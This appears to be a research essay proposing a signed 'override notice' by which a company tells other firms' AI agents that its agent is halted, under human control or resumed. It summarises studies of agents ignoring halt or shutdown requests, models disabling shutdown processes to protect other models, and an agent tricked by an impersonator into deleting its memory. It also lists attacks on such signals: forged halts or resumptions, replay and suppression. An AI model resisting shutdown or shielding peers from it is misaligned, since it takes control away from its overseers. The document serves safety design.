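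The closest existing vocabulary is in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, an October 2026 draft by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues. It proposes that agents report their condition to a status server, which passes it on to dashboards and other software. One condition is "paused", meaning an operator has suspended the agent and it accepts no new work. The protocol records this separately from the state of each task, so a task can stay open while its agent is paused.

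However, each status server covers a single deployment, and the draft includes no method for combining reports from several servers. The draft's "operator" can be software acting for a person, so a "paused" state does not prove that a person stepped in. The draft also has no state for a person doing the agent's work.

### How many states?

Each added state should let the receiver do something new. The table applies this test to the supplier's sales agent in the purchase.

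| The buyer's system can report | What the sales agent can newly do |
|---|---|
| "Unavailable" | Stop sending reminders and postpone risky work before its timeout expires |
| "Halted" or "human in control" | Save its questions during a halt, but put them to the person during a takeover |
| Either state, plus a reason | Recheck earlier messages if the buyer suspects an intruder; guess whether the order will go ahead |

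The takeover signal in the second row is the most useful addition. If the buyer's system reported only "unavailable" during a takeover, the sales agent would stay silent just when a person at the buyer could answer it. If the system reports the takeover, the agent can keep writing and repeat the terms, which that person may not have read.

Including the reason for an override adds less. Munirathinam's stop command has a list of possible reasons, including an operator's request, an anomaly, an exceeded budget and a suspected compromise. Most would not change what the supplier should do. A suspected compromise would, because an intruder might have written the message accepting the supplier's terms. But the buyer would send a separate security warning for that, since it concerns past messages and an override signal concerns what happens next. The minimal signal therefore has no reason field.

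The signal also needs a third state, "resumed", to end a halt or takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends throttling alongside pausing and termination. Milder measures like throttling don't need their own state, because a throttled agent still answers its counterparties, only more slowly.

### The fields

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
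| Notice number | 1 | Exposes duplicates and notices that arrive out of order |
| Agent and operator | Purchasing agent, the buyer | Identifies whose agent it is |
| Tasks covered | Quote for 90 units | Limits the effect to those tasks |
| State | Halted | Determines the receiver's duties |
| In effect since | 11:00 | Separates earlier messages from later ones |
| Valid until | 13:00 | Prevents the receiver from relying on old news |
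| Sender | The buyer's harness | Shows how the sender could know |
| Contact | Purchasing desk | Gives the receiver a person to ask |

The start time helps with messages that cross. If the purchasing agent sent an acceptance at 10:59 and it arrived at 11:01, the sales agent could tell that it was sent before the halt, as long as the two companies' clocks agreed.

The "valid until" time is when the notice expires, but a human halt lasts until someone releases the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines a pause that can end on a timeout, after which the agent carries on. That may suit an automatic check, but not a human halt. If a notice expires and no new one replaces it, the receiver should treat the agent's status as unknown. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, similarly blocks new high-risk actions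 when the state is unknown or the record has a gap.

The sender must also choose whether to report at regular intervals or only when something happens. Under the ASP draft, each agent chooses a reporting interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and the server marks an agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals of silence. That frequency suits software monitoring its own agents. Between companies, the harness could send a notice whenever the state changes and renew it before it expires. A three-hour halt with two-hour notices would take two notices and a "resumed" message for each counterparty.

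### Who sends it, and how far it travels

The harness is the natural sender because it carries out the stop and can keep a list of open tasks outside the agent. If the harness fails too, the operator's staff can send the notice by hand, provided they keep a copy of that list elsewhere.

An intermediary could also report that an agent has gone silent, as the broker does for warehouse robots. But the robot writes the broker's message in advance, so its timestamp is always out of date, as VDA notes, and the message cannot show why the connection broke. An intermediary between companies should therefore report "connection lost" rather than "halted" unless the operator has told it that the agent was halted.

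The agent should not be able to announce that it has resumed. Similarly, in the ASP draft, an agent's own reports cannot lift a quarantine that an operator has imposed.

How to treat a subcontracted agent depends on whom it works for. Suppose the purchasing agent has hired another company's agent to check customs rules. The customs agent works for the buyer, so the buyer's harness should notify it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for running agents, requires that revoking an agent's authority stop new delegated work and define what happens to operations under way. A notice alone cannot do that, so the harness would also have to send the customs agent a stop command.

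The haulier, by contrast, may have hired a driver from a firm the buyer has never heard of. The haulier should work out whether the halt affects the driver and, in its own name, pass on any change.

None of the forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop* fully explains when operation may resume. For resumption, *OpenAgenet* proposes confirming the agent's identity, the scope of its authority and the order of events. The client must reconfirm any requests that the system rejected during the suspension before they go out again. In the purchase, a "resumed" notice would reopen the conversation, and the two agents would restate the terms before either relied on them.

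### What receivers should do

| Status | Irreversible steps | Reservations | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | Hold those that depend on the task | Keep until their normal expiry, with no duty to extend | Send no reminders; take urgent matters to the contact |
| Human in control | Hold until the person confirms the terms | Keep until their normal expiry; consider a request to extend | Put questions to the person and include the terms |
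| Resumed | Proceed once both sides have restated the terms | Check which have expired | Deal with the agent again |
| Unknown | Hold | Apply normal timeouts | Ask the contact |

These would be duties under a standard or contract that the receiver had accepted. The notice itself still orders nothing.

A firm contract complicates the duty to hold because it remains binding after the halt. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the same principle in its proposed rules for testing agents. If the buyer had formally confirmed the order before the halt, the supplier might miss its delivery date by waiting. The sales agent should then pass the matter to a person at the supplier. That person can ask the buyer whether to proceed and who will pay for any delay.

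Receivers should also not hand the halted task to another agent unless the operator authorizes it. A person may have stopped the purchasing agent because its order was wrong, and a backup agent that completed the same order would undo the halt. Wang, He and colleagues make the related point that replacing the software in a role does not automatically transfer the role's authority or obligations. If a second agent from the buyer offers to finish the purchase, the sales agent should check with the contact first.

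### The purchase, worked three ways

In this invented case, the purchasing agent has accepted 90 units at 10 each, with formal confirmation to follow. The supplier plans to cut the units to length at noon, before the confirmation arrives, to meet the delivery date. The supplier's offer is open until 17:00. The haulier is holding a lorry until 15:00 and has hired a driver from another firm.

At 11:00 an employee of the buyer notices that the length may be wrong and halts the agent. At 12:45 the employee takes over the order and corrects the length. At 13:30 the employee hands the order back to the agent.

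Under addressed notice, the buyer's harness would send the sales agent three messages:

- Notice 1, 11:01: "Purchasing agent halted since 11:00. Covers your quote for 90 units. Valid until 13:00. Contact: purchasing desk."
- Notice 2, 12:45: "A person is handling your quote for 90 units. Valid until 15:00. Contact: purchasing desk."
- Notice 3, 13:30: "Purchasing agent resumed on your quote for 90 units. Please restate the terms before we confirm."

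The booking agent would receive similar notices about the lorry. An open broadcast would have to be vaguer, because the buyer would not want to publish its orders. It might read, "The buyer's purchasing agent has been halted since 11:00. Valid until 13:00."

| Time | Open broadcast | Addressed notice | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:01 | Everyone listening learns of the halt | The sales and booking agents learn of it | Nobody outside the buyer learns of it |
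| 11:05 | The supplier postpones the cut; the driver's firm reassigns its driver; a losing supplier lowers its price | The supplier postpones the cut; the haulier keeps the lorry and driver | Both companies carry on as planned |
| 12:00 | The units remain uncut | The units remain uncut | The supplier cuts 90 units to the wrong length |
| 12:45 | The employee corrects the length but also gets questions about unrelated orders | The employee corrects the length | The employee emails the correction too late |
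| 13:30 | The agent resumes | The agent resumes | The agent resumes and asks for replacements |
| 13:40 | The companies confirm; the haulier looks for another driver | The companies confirm the order and lorry | The supplier has no more units that day |
| 14:00 | The supplier cuts the units | The supplier cuts the units | The supplier and buyer argue over the wasted units |
| 15:00 | The lorry leaves if the haulier has found a driver | The lorry leaves with the units | The haulier releases the lorry |

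Both kinds of signal save goods worth 900, but only because the supplier planned to cut them at noon, before formal confirmation. A phone call at 11:05 could also have saved them, but the employee would have needed to know about the planned cut.

An open broadcast reaches the driver's firm, which was not on the buyer's list, but the firm reacts badly because it cannot tell whether its job is affected. If it had followed the duties above, it would have kept the driver and asked the haulier. The losing supplier's lower price might help the buyer, but it shows that a broadcast can start new negotiations while the employee is still checking the old one.

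Addressed notice would not have helped the booking agent if the harness had left the haulier off its list of open tasks. A receiver missing from the list cannot tell that it was left out, so the operator would need to check the list after a halt.

### Sending it through A2A

An A2A extension could carry the signal, and existing extensions are similar in form. Twilio, a communications company, built one that reports how quickly an agent responds, according to Google. AP2, a payments protocol for agents, is also available as an extension, and each agent that supports it lists its role on its agent card.

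An extension should not add a new value to A2A's list of task states. *Extensions in A2A*, a guide to the mechanism, advises developers to keep an existing state and add detail in the metadata. Its example marks a "working" task as "generating image". An override extension could likewise add this to a message about the supplier's task:

```json
"override-notice/v1": {
  "notice": 1,
  "state": "halted",
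  "since": "11:00",
  "validUntil": "13:00",
  "sender": "harness",
  "contact": "purchasing desk"
}
```

A real extension would have a full web address as its name and would use complete dates. The message already contains the task's identifier, and the buyer's login shows which company sent it.

When the supplier's task is at "input required", the sales agent would normally treat the next message as the answer it was waiting for. The extension's rules must therefore state that an override notice is not an answer and leaves the task at "input required". If the supplier halted its own agent instead, the same data would go in the task's status, where a buyer that missed the update could still find it.

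The A2A Protocol doesn't provide that backup for messages from the buyer, so the harness should resend a notice until the supplier's software returns the notice's number. VDA 5050 similarly requires fleet control, after revoking a robot's permission, to assume that the permission still applies until the robot acknowledges the change.

The companies can also check for support before anything goes wrong. When a client asks to use extensions, the server should reply with a list of those it has activated. The buyer would then know from the first reply whether the supplier's software can read an override notice. If it can't, an employee should be ready to phone.

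### Could one halt spread through many companies?

If every company that received a signal paused its own agent and sent a new signal, a single halt could spread quickly. If each company informed three others that had not yet heard, the halt would reach 120 companies in four steps (3, then 9, 27 and 81), most of them unconnected to the original order. This is a good reason not to require every receiver to pause on every signal.

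The duties above limit the spread in two ways. First, the sales agent pauses only the irreversible steps that depend on the buyer's quote and keeps working for other customers. Second, the supplier has no override of its own to announce, because nobody there has halted the sales agent. The supplier might tell a steelmaker that it needs a delivery a day later, but that is an ordinary notice of delay. Such delays would spread even without override signals, often with less warning.

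Each hold also needs an end. Wang, He and colleagues require a hold to record what would lift it, its deadline and what happens when the deadline passes. For the postponed cut, these might be:

- The hold ends when the buyer confirms the terms.
- The deadline is 16:00, the latest time at which cutting could still meet the delivery date.
- If the buyer has not confirmed by then, someone at the supplier calls the purchasing desk, and the offer lapses at 17:00 unless the two companies agree otherwise.

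These limits work less well when many people halt their agents at once. If a security flaw in a popular model made fifty buyers stop their purchasing agents on the same morning, a supplier could receive fifty legitimate notices, none of which had spread from company to company. Holding every order could leave the supplier's workshop idle, and the reservations might all expire that afternoon. The supplier would need to limit how much work its agents may put on hold before a person decides which orders to continue.

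## Would the receiving agents act on it?

A duty to postpone an irreversible step protects nobody if the supplier's agent misses the notice or proceeds anyway. No published experiment appears to have tested an override signal sent from one company's system to another company's agent. The closest evidence comes from tests of how agents respond when they are told to stop their own work, or when a partner goes silent or changes course.

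### Orders from a server

The Recuse Signal, Munirathinam's line of text from a server to an agent, starts with "RECUSE/" and a version number, followed by a directive and details such as a reason, an audit number and an expiry date. A few plain sentences for AI agents come after it. There are four directives:

- "Deny" means that the agent must not start.
- "Throttle" means that it may proceed slowly.
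- "Warn" means that it may proceed but should acknowledge the notice.
- "Halt" means that it must stop partway through its work.

The tests ran over SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote computer. For the first three directives, an agent had to check how full a server's disk was, and the notice appeared when it connected. Each model had 20 trials per directive. Under "deny", GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. The open model Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in three trials and withdrew in none of them.

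In a smaller experiment on "deny", agents completed the task when there was no notice, which showed that the notice had caused the withdrawals. Other instructions could outweigh the notice. When the agent's instructions said that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four out of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and the coding agent Claude Code still withdrew.

Agents that saw "throttle" or "warn" never withdrew, so they did not treat every notice as an order to leave. But "throttle" did not slow them down, and in 100 "warn" trials no agent acknowledged the warning. This is discouraging for override signals, which are also only reports. A sales agent that silently carried on after a halt notice would leave the supplier's staff unaware that anything had happened.

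### Noticing a halt and obeying it

In the test of the "halt" directive, the agent's task was to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, and then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, Munirathinam inserted the halt either in the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. An agent counted as noticing the halt if its final message mentioned it, and as stopping if it issued no more commands.

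| Models | Where the halt appeared | Noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Separate message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first experiment, the two OpenAI models did not stop in any of the 40 trials. Moving the halt out of the command output made them notice it every time, but they still ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They usually finished the check before mentioning that someone had told them to stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its trials with the halt in the command output, so the failure is not common to all models.

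These are small pilot tests by a single author, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's result runs from 56% to 94%. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. The task was short and harmless, and an agent that runs two more read-only commands before reporting the halt may still be in the process of stopping. An override signal would require less of the receiving agent, because the sales agent could continue its task and postpone a single step.

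### What newer models do

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They cut off recordings of agents doing programming work, each at a chosen point, then added a request to stop and noted how the model responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their trusted operator.

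Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases on each set. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks.

The models failed to comply much more often without the signature check and the instructions explaining it. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23% and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. In 77% of the failures without the check, the model neither stopped nor said that it was refusing or postponing the request. A buyer therefore could not assume that a supplier's agent had accepted a notice just because it had raised no objection.

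These results support using a format that receivers know about in advance and can verify. However, some models confirmed the signature and still kept working. Some of the most compliant models also obeyed stop requests that the researchers had planted in files, so readiness to stop is not always good.

The wording of a request also affected how agents responded. One request stated that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, a limit on how much text it may process, and must stop at once. The model Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A sales agent might similarly mistake a notice's expiry time for a deadline to finish the order.

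In the main experiment, models complied most often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. Like an override signal, this message reports a fact, but it also removes any reason to continue, which a temporary halt does not. Explicit instructions can also help. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), DeepMind researchers eliminated non-compliance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

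The requests in these experiments came from the agent's own operator or from a server it was using. A supplier's agent has less reason to defer to a buyer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to rank system messages first, then instructions from developers, users and tools, in that order. A buyer's notice might well reach the supplier's agent as tool output, which ranks last.

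A notice from the buyer is a customer's message, so it should not override the supplier's own instructions. The supplier can put the receiver's duties in its system message, for example by telling the agent never to schedule a cut while a valid notice shows that the buyer's agent is halted. The notice then only has to establish that fact, and the authority to act on it comes from the supplier.

### How agents treat each other's messages

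Agents may check such a fact for themselves. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three agents a shared message board and a software repair that they could not complete without breaking a rule. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code before endorsing it or changing course. A sales agent cannot inspect the buyer's harness, so it would need another way to check, such as verifying a signature or asking the contact named in the notice.

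*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a warning from one agent changed another's behaviour. The first agent told the second that a researcher's request resembled a known manipulation tactic, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. This was a single incident, and the agents already shared a chat channel.

An agent may correctly understand what its partner is doing and still fail to adapt. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studied this "belief-action gap" in cooperative games such as Overcooked, where players share a kitchen. The agents often kept following an outdated plan after correctly identifying a partner's new activity.

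The researchers narrowed the gap by adding a separate statistical program that tracks the partner's actions. When those actions contradict the program's current estimate, it interrupts the agent and makes it replan. Simpler triggers could earn similar scores, but only by making the agent replan more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often. With an override signal, the sales agent would learn directly that its partner's situation had changed, but software outside the model might still have to force it to reconsider its plan.

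Silence from a colleague can also slow an agent down or make it fail more often. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to collect facts from several colleagues, one of whom missed the first request and answered only after a reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 97.4% of the tasks, compared with 98.7% when everyone answered, but it needed almost five rounds of messages or waiting instead of about two. The success rate of a smaller model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, fell from 99.1% to 51.9%. After a real halt, no reminder would get an answer, so a notice could save the sales agent from sending any.

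In another test in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 45.8% when a colleague gave a plausible answer about the wrong place, period or measure, and in more than half of the cases the model didn't try to correct the mistake. An employee who takes over the purchase could make the same kind of error, so the sales agent should include the terms with its questions. If the employee changes the terms, the sales agent must also adjust partway through its work, which Zou and colleagues found difficult even for strong models.

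### Blocking actions in the harness

Because models vary so much, Munirathinam also tested a stop that does not depend on them. A small program in the harness scanned every tool result for the halt line and, on finding it, ended the agent's loop before the model could respond. Across six models, with 20 trials each, the program stopped the agent every time. Without the program, the models stopped in only 28 of 120 trials, 20 of which were Gemini's. In 60 trials without a halt, the program never stopped an agent.

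The program is written to end the loop whenever it finds the line, so the perfect score shows only that the code works. The advantage of using the harness is that it is predictable. When a message is shown to a model, the other text it is reading and its instructions to finish the task can outweigh that message, whereas a rule in ordinary software has the same effect however the model interprets the message.

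For an override signal, ending the whole loop would be excessive because the sales agent has other customers. The supplier's harness could instead block selected actions:

1. It reads the notice and marks the buyer's task as halted.
2. When the model tries to use a tool, the harness checks whether the action is irreversible and depends on that task.
3. It refuses to schedule the cut but still lets the agent answer questions, keep the reservation or work on another order.
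4. It lifts the block after the buyer's agent resumes and both sides restate the terms, or when a person at the supplier decides to proceed.

Microsoft describes a similar block in a tool that controls what agents spend. Once the tool halts a run, it blocks every later call on that run until an operator resumes it. Before halting a run, it tries milder measures, such as switching to a cheaper model, because halting a legitimate run would cause the kind of outage the tool is meant to prevent. A supplier has the same reason to block as few actions as possible.

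The harness cannot check whether the notice is true, or whether waiting would do more harm than going ahead. The harness also depends on accurate records of which actions belong to which order. If the sales agent buys extra steel for the 90 units under a general stock account, the harness may not link the purchase to the halted task. It also cannot block a cut that the supplier's workshop has already scheduled through a different system.

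*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes "personal firewalls" that would address part of this problem. Ordinary software would check a message's format and whether the receiver's rules allow it to trust the sender. A separate, isolated model would then assess the message's meaning, including whether the sender has the authority it claims. This second check could catch a manipulative message in the correct format, but it would again depend on a model's judgement. For a short notice with fixed fields, the software could do most of the checking.

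An agent that learns another agent has been halted might work against the halt. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect other models, for instance by disabling shutdown processes. The harness should therefore keep the full notice and pass on only what the model needs for its own task. "The cut is on hold; send questions to the purchasing desk" would be enough for the sales agent.

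### Learning from another agent's interruptions

An override signal can be useful even if the receiving agent never reads it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that in reinforcement learning, where agents try actions and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, interrupting one agent can distort what others learn.

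Their introductory example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that following closely prevents the braking that slows it down. Adam becomes afraid to brake even on a snowy road, although his brakes still work.

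The paper analyses Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate of the total reward it can expect from each action in each situation. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)*

Here α sets how quickly the agent learns and γ sets how much future rewards count. To remove the distortion, each agent also receives a flag after every step showing whether anyone interrupted an agent during that step. If somebody did, the agent discards the step instead of applying the rule above.

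A game from the paper's proof shows the effect. The numbers are invented for this example. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. There is only one situation, and future rewards do not count, so γ is 0. B always chooses 0 unless people interrupt it and make it choose 1, which they do in six rounds out of ten. A sees only its own choice and its reward, and occasionally tries each option.

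| | A's estimate for 0 | A's estimate for 1 | A's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interruptions without a flag | About 0.4 | About 0.6 | 1 |
| Interruptions with a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, a single unmarked interruption lowers A's estimate of the value of action 0 from 1 to 0.9. After many such interruptions, A switches to action 1. If people then stop interrupting B, A's usual choice earns nothing until A has relearned the game.

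El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that if agents keep exploring and discard steps marked as interrupted, the frequency of human interruptions does not affect each update. Under this learning rule, agents that can see everyone's actions do not need the flag, because they can attribute a lost reward to what the other agent did. A supplier's agent usually cannot see all those actions. The proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table and fully observe a limited number of situations, so it does not automatically extend to the neural networks behind today's agents.

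The proof also assumes that people's decisions to interrupt do not depend on the step's outcome, but in business, people often step in because something has gone wrong. If buyers halt their agents when a supplier's sales agent misdescribes a product, discarding those deals would remove the sales agent's mistakes from its training data. The supplier would do better to set marked deals aside for review than to delete them all.

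If a supplier trains its sales agent on past deals, an unexplained halt looks like a failed negotiation. The agent might learn to avoid terms that had nothing to do with the halt. Like Bob's car, it might also learn to make it harder for people to step in, for example by pressing for confirmation before anyone at the buyer can review the order. An override signal would give the supplier the flag it needs to tell overrides from failed negotiations. The signal could arrive hours after the deal collapsed, as long as it came before the next round of training. The minimal signal's fields would be enough, because the flag in the paper shows only that an interruption occurred.

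## Could the signal be forged?

If a supplier's harness blocks a cut whenever a halt notice arrives, anyone who can fake a notice can delay the cut. Polish railways have had the same problem for years with faked radio signals that stop trains.

### Stop commands that anyone could send

Poland's "radio-stop" signal triggers the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. It has no encryption or authentication, and the instructions for producing it are public, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). On the night of 25 August 2023, someone used it in north-west Poland and delayed more than 20 services. Two days later, police in Białystok arrested two men, including a police officer. Prosecutors accused the men of sending the signal three times that morning. The following Tuesday, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains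 in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. The cybersecurity site Niebezpiecznik refused to call these incidents hacking, because nobody needed to break into a system.

The network operator, PKP PLK, said passengers were never in danger. Its head explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that dispatchers contact the driver immediately after a stop and that trains move on within minutes if the signal was false. But SecurityWeek reported that traffic near Szczecin took a few hours to resume. In a later case, a 57-year-old man was arrested after stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and Poland's Internal Security Agency accused him of risking a major disaster (ABW, 2025). A single false stop may delay a train by only a few minutes, but an attacker who can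 repeat it at will can also choose the most dangerous place to do it.

Fixing the signal is slow because both the network and the train companies must replace their radios. The operator put the cost at about 200 million złoty, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. In a letter to parliament, Poland's infrastructure ministry reported plans to study a version that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). It said the analogue system must stay until digital radio is running, but could not give a date for that.

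American freight trains have a similar weakness. According to SecurityWeek, a device on the last car sends data to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) that the radio link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from a message to reveal transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false command, so an attacker within radio range could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. As of September 2025, CISA knew of no such attack. The industry is working on replacement equipment, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, planned no software fix because the flaw is in the shared protocol.

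Newer products have the same flaw. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Elecbrakes Bluetooth Vulnerabilities Expose Trailers to Forced Braking* that someone near a trailer could apply its brakes over Bluetooth without logging in.

Letting anyone use a stop control can be sensible. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press because the danger is easy to recognise and stopping is generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. But a person has to be next to the escalator to press its button, whereas a forger could send thousands of override signals over the internet from another country.

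### False alerts, false positions and a copied name

A false signal can also come from a genuine sender. In November 2019, a pilot at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport set off a hijack alert by mistake, which brought a large police response and closed part of the terminal. Authentication would not have caught the error, since the alert came from the aircraft.

Ships' AIS broadcasts have no authentication, so outsiders can forge them. In June 2021, AIS data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Russian forces confronted the same destroyer off Crimea a few days later, when a false track could easily have passed for evidence of a provocation. The webcams exposed the forgery because they did not depend on AIS.

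*Agents of Chaos* describes the closest case among AI agents, an experiment in which researchers tried to misuse agents on the chat service Discord. An agent called Ash was already talking to one researcher in a channel when the researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner.

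Ash then deleted the files holding its memory and settings, and let the stranger change its name and reassign administrative access. The paper's summary of the case also lists a system shutdown among the orders Ash complied with, although a caption describes only preparations for one. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt worked. The user number, which was the reliable evidence of identity, was available in both channels, but Ash did not check it in the second. A supplier should therefore make its harness check the sender of every override signal, so that the check doesn't depend on what a model remembers.

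### Four attacks on an override signal

An attacker can forge a notice, reuse an old one or block a real one. Forging a halt and forging a resumption are listed as separate attacks here because their effects are so different. The examples continue the hypothetical purchase, in which the supplier is about to cut 90 units to length.

| Attack | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| False halt | A fake notice makes the supplier postpone the cut | A rival supplier, if the delivery is late; another buyer who wants the units; a blackmailer |
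| False resumption | A fake notice tells the supplier that the halted agent is back | An intruder who altered the order and needs it to go through |
| Replay | Someone records a genuine "resumed" notice and sends it again during a later halt | The same intruder, who no longer has to forge anything |
| Suppression | Someone blocks the genuine halt notice | The intruder again; a supplier that would rather cut the units and send the bill |

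A false signal to resume is usually worse than a false signal to halt, because it unblocks a step that nobody can undo. A false halt delays work that the supplier can still do later.

The minimal signal's fields already offer some protection against replay. The supplier's software can reject a notice that has expired, belongs to another task, or has a number no higher than the last one it accepted. Ghumare points out that A2A explicitly allows duplicate webhook deliveries, so the software needs these checks anyway.

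Suppression is harder to counter because the supplier has no message to examine. The buyer's harness can resend a notice until the supplier acknowledges it. If no acknowledgement arrives, the buyer at least learns that something is wrong and can phone. The supplier can also check before it does anything irreversible. At 11:55 its harness could send the buyer's harness a random number and ask whether the agent is still active. A reply that includes the number must be new. If no reply arrives, the supplier should not cut yet.

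### How a digital signature works

These checks are little use if an attacker can write a convincing notice from scratch. A shared password would keep out strangers, but the supplier would know it too and could forge notices from the buyer. A digital signature avoids this by using two related keys. The buyer signs with a private key that it never shares, and the supplier checks the signature with a public key that anyone may see.

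In an example of RSA, one widely used method, with tiny numbers, the buyer multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. Its public key consists of 33 and the exponent 3. Its private key is the exponent 7, which anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out.

1. The buyer's software reduces the notice to a number called a hash. Suppose the hash is 4. Real hashes are so long that two different notices practically never share one.
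2. The software raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. The supplier receives the notice and the signature. It raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
4. The supplier calculates the notice's hash itself. If that is also 4, the signature is valid.

If a forger changes "halted" to "resumed", the hash might become 5, and the old signature would no longer match. The forger would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. With only 33 candidates, anyone could soon find that it is 14. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, so trying every candidate is hopeless, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to recover the two primes.

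A2A identifies companies by their logins, but the purchasing agent may use the same login as the harness around it. If an intruder has manipulated the agent and an employee halts it, any part of it that is still running could send "resumed" through the buyer's account. Signing each notice with a key that only the harness can use would prevent that. The signature also stays with the notice when someone forwards it, so a haulier could show its driver's firm that the notice came from the buyer.

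### Certificates for cars

The supplier still has to know that a public key belongs to the buyer, not an impostor. Two companies that trade regularly can exchange keys when they sign their contract. Cars often receive messages from cars they have never encountered before, so V2X relies on certificates, in which an authority vouches for a key with its own signature. A car signs its messages and supplies its certificate, and other cars check both.

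A V2X certificate also limits what its holder may claim. An ordinary car cannot pass itself off as an ambulance, because its certificate doesn't include that permission. Companies could use the same idea to let a harness, but not the agent inside it, announce halts and resumptions.

V2X certificates are short-lived and do not name the car, because a lasting identity would let others track it.

A certified car can still send false data if a sensor is broken or its computer has been hacked. Misbehaviour detection flags messages that cannot be true, such as those in which a car jumps 200 metres from one message to the next or occupies the same spot as another car. A receiving car can also compare a message with data from its own cameras and radar. It can then report suspect messages to an authority, which looks for patterns across reports from many cars.

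If the authority decides a car is unreliable, it can revoke the car's credentials. The American design distributes a list of revoked certificates, which protects only cars that have received the latest version. The European design mainly stops issuing new certificates to the car, so other cars may keep trusting it until its current certificates expire.

A supplier has much less to compare a notice with, but it might see that a "halted" agent is still sending offers, or that one buyer's agent is always halted an hour before a price rises. If an authority revokes the key that signs a buyer's notices, the supplier should treat the status of the buyer's agent as unknown and recheck recent notices.

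Certificate authorities can also be deceived. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes a flaw in how one authority verified email addresses. Attackers could have used it to obtain valid certificates for major web domains. Software that trusted the authority would then have accepted an impostor's agent as genuine.

### Signed agent cards

A2A uses signatures to protect agent cards. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address. A client that accepts the card sends its work to the attacker.

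To sign a card, the operator's software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and removes optional spacing, so that the signer and the verifier use the same text. It then adds a signature, the name of the key and usually an address where others can fetch the public key. If an attacker alters the address in a signed card, the signature check fails.

The attacker can still remove the old signature and sign the altered card with a new key. The new signature will be valid, and a supplier that fetches the key from the address given in the card still won't know who owns the key. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key.

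Signed cards only partly protect override signals, because the signature covers the card but not the agent's later messages, and the buyer's purchasing agent may have no card at all. An override extension would need a signature on each notice, covering its number, task and expiry time. Operators could reuse A2A's signature format for cards, but the supplier would need another way to get the buyer's key, such as through the contract.

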